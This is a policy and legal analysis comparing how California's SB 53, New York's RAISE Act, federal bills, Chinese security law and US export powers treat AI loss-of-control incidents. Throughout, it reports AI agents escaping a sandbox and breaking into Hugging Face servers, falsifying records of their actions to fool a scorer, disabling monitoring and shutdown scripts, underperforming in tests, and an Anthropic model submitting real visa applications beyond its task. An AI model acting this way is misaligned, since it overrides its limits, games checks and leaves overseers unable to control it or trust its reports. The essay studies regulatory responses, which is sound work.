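SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the possible harm. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

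- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk can meet this definition before it hurts anyone, as long as it is foreseeable and material. But evading control is not enough. An idle copy of a model may well pose a catastrophic risk under the Act if the model could disable a power grid, but not if the model is weak. The definition fits the accumulation case badly, because a model that trades lawfully commits none of the listed crimes. The state would have to show that the model had evaded control and that its growing resources could foreseeably lead to a disaster in a single incident.

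California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. These duties apply even if no one has been harmed. They also apply before a model goes on sale, which is a clear advantage over the EU's AI Act. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

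### Incidents that a developer must report

The Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and a developer has 15 days after discovering one to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

| Incident | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal | Yes, it must result in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes, harm must result |
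| Loss of control of a model | Yes, it must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but it must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

In the copying case, the developer would not have to report anything until the copy contributed to a death or injury, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get out. The concealment case is the only one of the four that the list covers without an injury, and only if the deception shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. The list does not include the accumulation case. It also leaves out ordinary break-ins, because damage to a company's property counts only if it reaches the scale of a catastrophe.

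The Act shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. For example, if an escaped model were about to shut down a hospital's systems, its developer would have to report within 24 hours only if the model had also deceived the developer or had already hurt someone.

The whistleblower rules are broader. Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company may not punish them for it. A safety engineer could therefore report an idle copy of a dangerous model that the company had no duty to report.

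### The amendments of 2025

The injury requirement was a late addition to the bill. The version of 8 July 2025, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), required a report whenever anyone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights or removed them, whether or not anyone was injured. It also covered deception without requiring proof of increased risk. Loss of control had to cause some harm, but "damage to rights in money or property" was enough.

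Under that version, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been reportable, because the company had to rebuild machines and pay for specialists. The copying case would have been reportable as soon as the developer discovered it.

Legislators weakened the bill on 29 August and again on 5 September. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, traced the injury requirement for stolen weights to the second set of changes. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the amendments and describes them as meant to address opponents' concerns. One narrowed the range of events that developers must report by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature also widened the range of dangers that developers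 must assess by lowering the number of deaths or injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

It is not clear who asked for the injury requirement. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, campaigners and academics. Wiener's staff could not say who had made individual edits. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further changes. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), they complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days and that $1 million is too much for a paperwork error.

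Only the whistleblower chapter keeps any of the earlier wording. It still counts stolen model weights as a critical safety incident if they lead to property damage. This affects only which employees have protection and creates no duty to report.

### Whether the July intrusion was reportable

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The office later added that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Herbosch reached the opposite conclusion about the EU's rules. Snow was clearly right about three of California's four kinds of incident, since nobody died or suffered a bodily injury and there is no sign that the losses came near $1 billion.

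The deception category is more open to argument. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's test was meant to make the agents attack its targets, not to mislead OpenAI.

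The state would still have to show that the agents used deception against their developer. They falsified some records of their own actions, but apparently to fool a scoring program rather than people. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI's scorer was part of its monitoring and that the Act does not require the model to have intended to deceive a person.

The last condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as dangerous conduct, and a group of agents that can break into one company may be able to do far more damage elsewhere. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally. The argument for reporting is therefore reasonable, but Snow's reading is more natural because the agents got out mostly by hacking rather than deception.

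The state would have learned little from a report on the July attack, because OpenAI announced its agents' involvement a day after finding out, well within the 15-day deadline. A duty to report would have been more useful in May, when the agents first reached the internet. The deception category may also matter more for the agents OpenAI described in October, which could suppress alerts and disable monitoring inside the company. If agents did this outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it even if nobody was hurt.

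### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

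The word "could" means the proposal would not require an injury, but it would still require that a third party's security be at stake. It would cover the break-in case, but not a model that copied itself to a server it had properly rented or earned money through honest trade, because neither act bypasses anyone's security. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. That would help prevent the copying and concealment cases, but it would not inform the state about them.

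Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition. He argues that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring, which would create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also accepts that the protections may be necessary. His objection would be much weaker if the new duties applied only to developers above the existing $500 million revenue threshold.

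The request came in the last days of the legislative session. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, according to Forkast. SB 813 would require independent risk assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. The other two concern children's safety and biological threats. Independent assessors might notice a loss of control that a company had missed or played down, but none of the four bills addresses SB 53's definition of an incident.

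Newsom's office points out that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and developers covered, not to the list of reportable incidents.

### Holding a developer to its own framework

A large developer can break SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, even if no incident occurs. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

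OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, lists loss of control as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control.

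OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. But if it never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it has a different problem, because the Act requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. OpenAI's best defense may be that it wrote the tiers for European law, whose term "systemic risk" appears throughout the framework's headings, and that its other tests met California's requirements.

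When a framework's wording is unclear, the company that wrote it has an advantage in arguing about what it means. In an earlier dispute, in February, the Midas Project made a similar accusation about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. On OpenAI's reading, extra safeguards were necessary only if a model that posed a high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and this one could not.

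Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint largely fits that prediction, but it is still the most promising use of SB 53 against loss of control, because the attorney general would need to prove only that OpenAI had failed to do what it promised.

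### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a broader definition of an incident. The definition covered the theft or escape of a model, a failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request. Such an event was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as quoted by San Francisco Public Press. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

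This wording suits all four test cases better than California's. An escaped copy would be reportable if the model was dangerous enough. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring, or kept acquiring computing power without being asked to, would also be reportable if the developer could see that the danger had grown. The weakness is that developers would judge the risk themselves, so a company that wanted to stay silent could decide that the evidence was not yet demonstrable.

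Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended Act takes most of its definitions from SB 53, apparently including the injury requirement for loss of control. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with California's. Faster reporting is useful in an emergency, but the deadline applies only to reportable events, which would apparently exclude a loss of control that injures no one.

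Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but not to keep particular evidence or investigate in a particular way. In the concealment case, the model may have altered the surviving records, so an investigator would need independent copies.

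### A federal definition without injury

By contrast, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from releasing the most advanced AI systems unless they take part in testing by the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario by what the system does, such as acting against its instructions, going beyond its intended scope, changing its safety limits without permission, pursuing goals its designers did not intend, or subverting oversight or attempts to shut it down. A separate definition of scheming covers systems that hide their abilities or aims from the people in charge of them. Nobody has to be hurt for these definitions to apply, except perhaps under a final catch-all for unpredictable behaviour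 harmful to humanity.

All four test cases fit, but so do many minor events. For example, a chatbot that answers in French after a user asked for English has acted against its instructions. If developers had to report every such event, the serious ones would be hard to find.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent incident at Anthropic in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic itself told the government. The incident was a loss of control under the federal bill, but it was not reportable under SB 53 because nobody was hurt and the model was not trying to deceive Anthropic. New York's original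 test would probably have excluded it too, because 20 incomplete forms are weak evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties.

The original RAISE Act's definition seems the best of these, since it requires evidence of a serious danger but not an injury. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force made a broader demand that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then appointed an official to design a process for doing so.

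### The case for waiting

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's first and much stricter bill. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training began, to be able to shut their models down, and to submit to audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as a response to, among other things, "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

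Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom took a more moderate position, agreeing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe but rejecting a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, an objection that applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

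A better argument for requiring an injury before a company has to report is that a company and a court can usually agree on whether an injury occurred. Whether the risk of catastrophe has increased is a matter of judgement, and a company could face a $1 million penalty for judging it wrongly. Reports also contain sensitive details, and the trade groups that opposed SB 53 warned that the state's collection of risk assessments could attract criminals and foreign governments.

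However, the practical burden seems manageable. An office with a few specialists could read a report on each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted. Reports under SB 53 are already exempt from California's public records law. Legislators could also reduce the risk of unfair penalties by protecting companies that make reasonable judgements in good faith, as the Act already does for false statements.

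The need for evidence is also an argument against the injury requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed, so the Act makes companies produce evidence for later laws. The report calls the Act a critical first step but says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under the injury requirement, officials do not get this information until someone is hurt, and in the meantime opponents of regulation can say that there is no evidence.

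Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of an incident was close to that of the original RAISE Act. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. An auditor might have noticed the weak sandbox, but a shutdown switch helps only if someone knows it is needed, and it would not stop a copy running on someone else's server. CSIS notes that SB 1047 also put duties on companies that supply computing power. Those duties applied only when a customer rented enough to train a very large model, so a single copy on a rented server would not have triggered them.

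Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, compared AI to national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

### Federal preemption

Under federal preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Developers have an understandable reason to want it. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked how America would have won the Space Race if each state had regulated transistors. A national rule also makes sense in principle because the harm from an escaped model would not be confined to California.

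Congress has so far failed to agree on a national standard. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium that would have largely stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. OpenAI now favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws that later become the basis for a national standard (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). This approach can weaken rules on loss of control. New York gave up a better definition of an incident partly to match California's, and a national standard based on both states' laws would presumably keep the injury requirement.

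Preemption could also leave a period with no working law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one federal proposal, warns that Congress could abolish state laws at once, while a federal system might take years to build. It adds that no agreed way to measure loss of control exists, and that the proposal would leave federal officials to develop one with the companies they were measuring. A version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The ban on state rules could survive even if a court later struck down the federal duties that replaced them.

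SB 53 already offers a way for developers to report only to the federal government, without preemption. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of compliance with California's rule if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could make the federal rule stricter than California's by requiring reports of escaped models that have not yet hurt anyone.

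## State security law and AI rules in China

Chinese officials can act against an AI system without waiting for an injury or even a complaint. Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law defines national security as a relative absence of danger and threats, at home or abroad, to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty, unity and territory, the people's welfare, economic and social development, and other major interests. The definition also includes the ability to keep the country in that condition.

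An official who applies this definition looks for a danger to the country, whether or not anyone has lost anything. In the copying case, an unsupervised copy of a highly capable model could qualify even if the server's owner is paid rent and has no complaint. The definition's reference to ability arguably fits the concealment case, because a model that disables monitoring weakens that ability.

The word "relatively" implies that no state can remove every danger. Germany's Constitutional Court acknowledged something similar about nuclear reactors. The law doesn't specify how much danger is too much, so officials decide.

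The National Security Law is binding, but it mostly gives the state general tasks, such as assessing risks and issuing warnings, and has no penalties of its own. Article 59, its most flexible power, provides for security reviews of foreign investments, key technologies, internet products and "other major matters and activities" that affect or may affect national security. That could cover the accumulation case, where every transaction is lawful. But officials would normally rely on a more specific statute to order a particular company to switch off a particular machine.

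### The Cybersecurity Law

The statute most likely to apply is the Cybersecurity Law, which has been in force since 2017 and covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. An amended version, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring and supervision of AI risks, but it imposes no duty on developers.

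The older duties are more useful. Network operators must keep logs for at least six months, plan for emergencies, deal promptly with weaknesses and intrusions, and report incidents to the authorities. The amendments also raised the fines, which depend heavily on the harm caused. The maximum is 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for an operator that neglects its basic security duties without causing harm, and 10 million yuan if a critical system loses its main function.

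Whether an incident must be reported also depends on its result. Under measures in force since November 2025, most operators must report a cybersecurity incident within four hours if it is at least "relatively major". Typical thresholds are a leak of more than a million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. An idle copy of a model would reach neither threshold. China's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but a developer could lose control of a model without having to report it.

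### Criminal offences and emergencies

Article 114 of China's Criminal Law sets a prison term of three to ten years for endangering public security by arson, flooding, explosion, spreading dangerous substances or "other dangerous means", even if no serious harm follows. This is a concrete endangerment offence, so a prosecutor must prove an actual danger to the public. Chinese scholars generally hold that the "other" means must be comparable to a fire or an explosion, so an idle copy of an AI system would not qualify.

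The offence also requires intention, which in Chinese law includes knowing that one's conduct will endanger the public and letting it happen. A manager who knew that agents were attacking a hospital and let them continue might therefore be guilty, while one who carelessly left a sandbox open would not. Carelessness is a crime under the next article only if it kills or seriously injures someone or causes heavy losses.

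The computer offences fit the break-in case better. Under a 2011 judicial interpretation, illegally controlling 20 or more computers is serious enough to prosecute, and OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Damaging a computer system is a separate crime if the consequences are serious. But both offences require intention, so a Chinese prosecutor would face much the same difficulty as an American one.

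An offence added in 2021 comes close to the concealment case. It punishes people who break safety rules at work by switching off safety monitors or alarms, or by falsifying their data, if this creates a real danger of a fatal accident. Legislators had mines and factories in mind, but the offence shows that Chinese criminal law already treats disabling safety equipment as a crime even when no one has been hurt.

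The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society, and it gives governments binding powers to contain a source of danger. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sets out what government bodies should prepare for, but it does not require AI developers to do anything.

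### The AI Safety Governance Framework

None of these laws mentions an AI model copying itself. The most explicit official language is in a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has appeared every September since 2024. It comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator.

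TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers. According to The Straits Times, it was the first Chinese AI safety framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The framework says a future AI system could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

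The second version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. According to the text quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), AI might end up "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power". The second version also introduced a principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap". He thinks the framework's core aim has changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

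Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also reads the principle as a guard against dangers to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites a commentary in which he describes the framework as bringing existential risks into policy. Both scholars extend the reasoning of Article 2 from the country to humanity. They start from a condition that the state should preserve, so their arguments don't require an injured person.

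The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click" controls for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that it also grades risks from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. That scale suits AI products better than escaped models. A single idle copy of an escaped model has no users and no application, so it could get a low grade on two of the three factors even if the model were extremely capable.

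TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. This third version describes existing models as doing much of what was earlier speculation. To complete a task, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The framework classes all this as a safety risk inherent in the model, along with familiar defects such as made-up answers.

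A separate box summarises reported incidents in which some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down and others deliberately did badly in tests. It also describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems. The box names no company, but this last description is a fair summary of what OpenAI's agents did in July.

The wording covers the accumulation case unusually well because the test is whether the model had authority to acquire the resources, regardless of whether the sellers were satisfied. The principle on loss of control now calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. The preface adds a concern about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or manage.

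The framework is still voluntary guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that it gives regulators a standard for judging companies. He expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from users. He also thinks AI agents need special attention because their actions online can now have physical effects.

His first argument is quite strong in China, where an AI company depends on the goodwill of the regulator that supervises its public services. TC260 can also turn guidance into technical standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for such standards four months after the first framework. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. But a standard needs a test that a company can pass or fail, and it is much easier to test whether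 a picture has a label than whether a model would copy itself.

### The May 2026 rules on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. In an official Q&A translated by Sinocism, a CAC official listed unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour among the reasons for the guidelines.

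The guidelines divide decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) explains that users must know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep ultimate control over them. Developers should also become better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour.

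This approach makes it fairly easy to identify a loss of control. An agent that rents a server and copies itself there without permission has exceeded its authority, and nobody has to show what the copy might do next. It is less clear who the "user" is when a developer runs thousands of agents in a test.

The document is titled "implementation opinions", a form that Chinese ministries use to set policy and direct officials. It has no scale of fines. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level groundwork for later regulation. Binding rules may come through standards. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the document supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security, and that officials are exploring a platform for registering agents.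 Registration could help in the copying case, since an unregistered agent would be irregular from the start, as under a licensing system.

### Xi's statement and the planned AI law

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese ministries take their priorities from the leader's statements, so the phrase may have more practical effect than most guidance, even though a speech is not a statute.

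Legislation has moved more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. On 31 July 2026, TMTPost reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, intended to speed up the law. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, announced faster work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and on rules for data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin pointed out the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

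Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for particular industries. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks better and actively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. For loss of control, the duty to disclose risks could be the most important part of the plan. If legislators kept it and made it compulsory, a developer might have to report an escaped copy before the copy did anything. If they required disclosure only of incidents, and defined an incident by its consequences as the existing reporting measures do, the developer might not have to report the escape until it caused harm.

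Wang justified the plans partly by this year's AI safety incidents around the world. In remarks carried by Sina Finance, the official said that a Chinese model had helped in the response to one of them, and argued that no single company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. (Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful.)

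### The copying case in China

If a Chinese company's model copied itself to a server rented from a Chinese hosting company, the developer would have the first chance to notice, from its own logs. The hosting company would see a paying customer using a lot of computing power, which is normal. But it would usually have checked the customer's identity, so the model would have needed a real person's details, which would give investigators a lead. The police can also inspect data centres for compliance with security rules.

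The authorities would probably learn of the copy only if the developer told them. The developer would have good reasons to, since it needs regulators' permission to offer its services and they would react badly to finding out later. But a copy that had harmed nothing would fall below the thresholds for compulsory reporting. The framework and the agent guidelines encourage better detection, but they do not clearly require developers to report such a copy.

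Once officials knew of the copying, they could act quickly. Article 58 of the amended Cybersecurity Law lets authorities at provincial level or above summon a network operator's representatives when they find a substantial security risk on the network, even if no incident has happened. The operator must then remove the danger. Both the developer and the hosting company are network operators, so officials could require one to search for copies and the other to switch off the server. This is probably the best existing legal basis for handling the copying case in China. The EU's AI Office has no comparable express power over a server's owner.

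If officials treated the copy as an incident, Article 57 would let them require technical measures to stop the harm from spreading. When protecting national security or investigating a crime, the police and the state security authorities can demand technical help from operators. In an extreme emergency, Article 60 allows the authorities to restrict communications across a region with the State Council's approval, though in practice a telephone call to the hosting company might well be enough.

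All these powers work best inside China. If the copy were on a server in Frankfurt, Chinese officials could put pressure on the developer but would need German help to reach the machine. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to start an AI dialogue, and ifeng reports that the two countries also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help if a model escaped to an American server, though a government may hesitate to tell a rival that one of its companies has lost control of a powerful model.

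Open-weight models are a bigger gap, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and neither they nor the CAC can recall the copies. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once. But the government encourages open models, and Wang Ruomeng promised in November that this would continue. China's powers to shut down a copy are therefore most useful for models whose weights a company keeps secret, or for published models that officials have found on a particular machine.

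### What officials enforce

China's binding AI-specific rules deal mostly with the content that AI systems show the public. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. They would not cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the July attack, which the EU's AI Act may not cover either.

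Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and expect this to remain a priority. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that labelling requirements and new rules for particular industries have driven stronger enforcement this year. Regulators who have spent years checking answers and labels may not be good at noticing that a model has disabled a log.

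Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC has deliberately avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and uses the annual framework to keep its influence. This caution is arguably reasonable, because TC260 can revise a technical document every year, while a statute written in 2023 would have been little help with agents that work together through a message board. But it also means that the clearest provisions on loss of control are the hardest to enforce.

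Chinese officials acknowledge some of the gaps. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components or the strength of safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and inspections by regulators. This system would be a considerable improvement if the third parties could publish their findings.

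### Contesting a decision

A Chinese company can challenge many fines and administrative orders in court, but this is much harder once officials treat the matter as a national security issue. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, for example, a lawful decision in a data security review is final. A developer that thought officials had misjudged its model would probably negotiate.

People outside the company have even fewer options. Suppose officials decided that an escaped copy was harmless and left it running. A worried resident could write to them, since the National Security Law lets citizens make criticisms and suggestions, but could not sue without a legal interest of their own. Public prosecutors can bring cases in the public interest, including against government bodies that fail to act, and most countries have no equally good way to handle cases where no particular person has been harmed.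 But prosecutors mainly use this power over pollution, food safety, public property and personal data. They would need a new basis to bring a case over AI containment, and they are part of the same state as the officials they would be challenging.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The public knows a good deal about the July attack because both companies published accounts of it. Chinese officials may learn of an escape sooner than American ones would, through inspections and private contact with companies, but the public might never hear of it. Researchers elsewhere would then be unable to learn from the failure.

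### The state's own systems

China's definition of security begins with the state's power to govern. Article 3 of the National Security Law calls the people's security the purpose of national security work and political security its foundation. When a private company loses control of a model, protecting either one usually requires the same response. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Communist Party's control, so the party has a strong motive to prevent this.

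State security law and AI rules may conflict when the AI system belongs to the state. If a police surveillance system began to widen its own access to data and conceal this from its operators, the officials best placed to notice would also be responsible for using it. They might regard the wider access as an advantage until the system did something they disliked. Mandatory standards for agents in public security could help, but the police would probably have a large role in applying them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has even less authority over military systems. At the United Nations in September, a Chinese diplomat urged governments to be cautious with military AI, but cited the risks of miscalculation and an arms race rather than loss of control.

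Officials may also be too quick to look abroad for danger. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. The concern is understandable after the July attack. But a ministry whose main job is finding foreign threats may be slower to suspect a Chinese model, particularly one the government relies on.

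In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, a collection of translated Chinese writing, David Cowhig (2026) dismisses much of the talk of AI catastrophe as a distraction. He believes Chinese leaders have been more interested in how AI might help them build the society they want. TC260's three frameworks are evidence that some Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. But both aims can lead the state to give AI a larger part in governing, and officials could gradually hand decisions to systems they no longer fully understand without ever seeing this as a threat to public order.

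## Security powers in the United States and the European Union

American and European authorities can also act on a danger before it hurts anyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used one such power against Anthropic, which responded by withdrawing two AI models from customers worldwide. The department did not have to show that the models had injured anyone, and it seems to have been worried about people misusing them rather than about the models escaping control.

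### What American officials have to find

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical information to foreigners. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires several government departments to identify emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The departments must allow public comment and consider whether a control would work and how it would affect American research. The Commerce Department then restricts exports of the technology, and can do so temporarily by telling a single company that it needs a licence.

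Another rule lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will benefit military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule does not specify how much risk is unacceptable. Officials normally refuse these licences.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Because of this foreign-origin requirement, the Act is poorly suited to an American model that escapes an American company's sandbox, however dangerous the model is.

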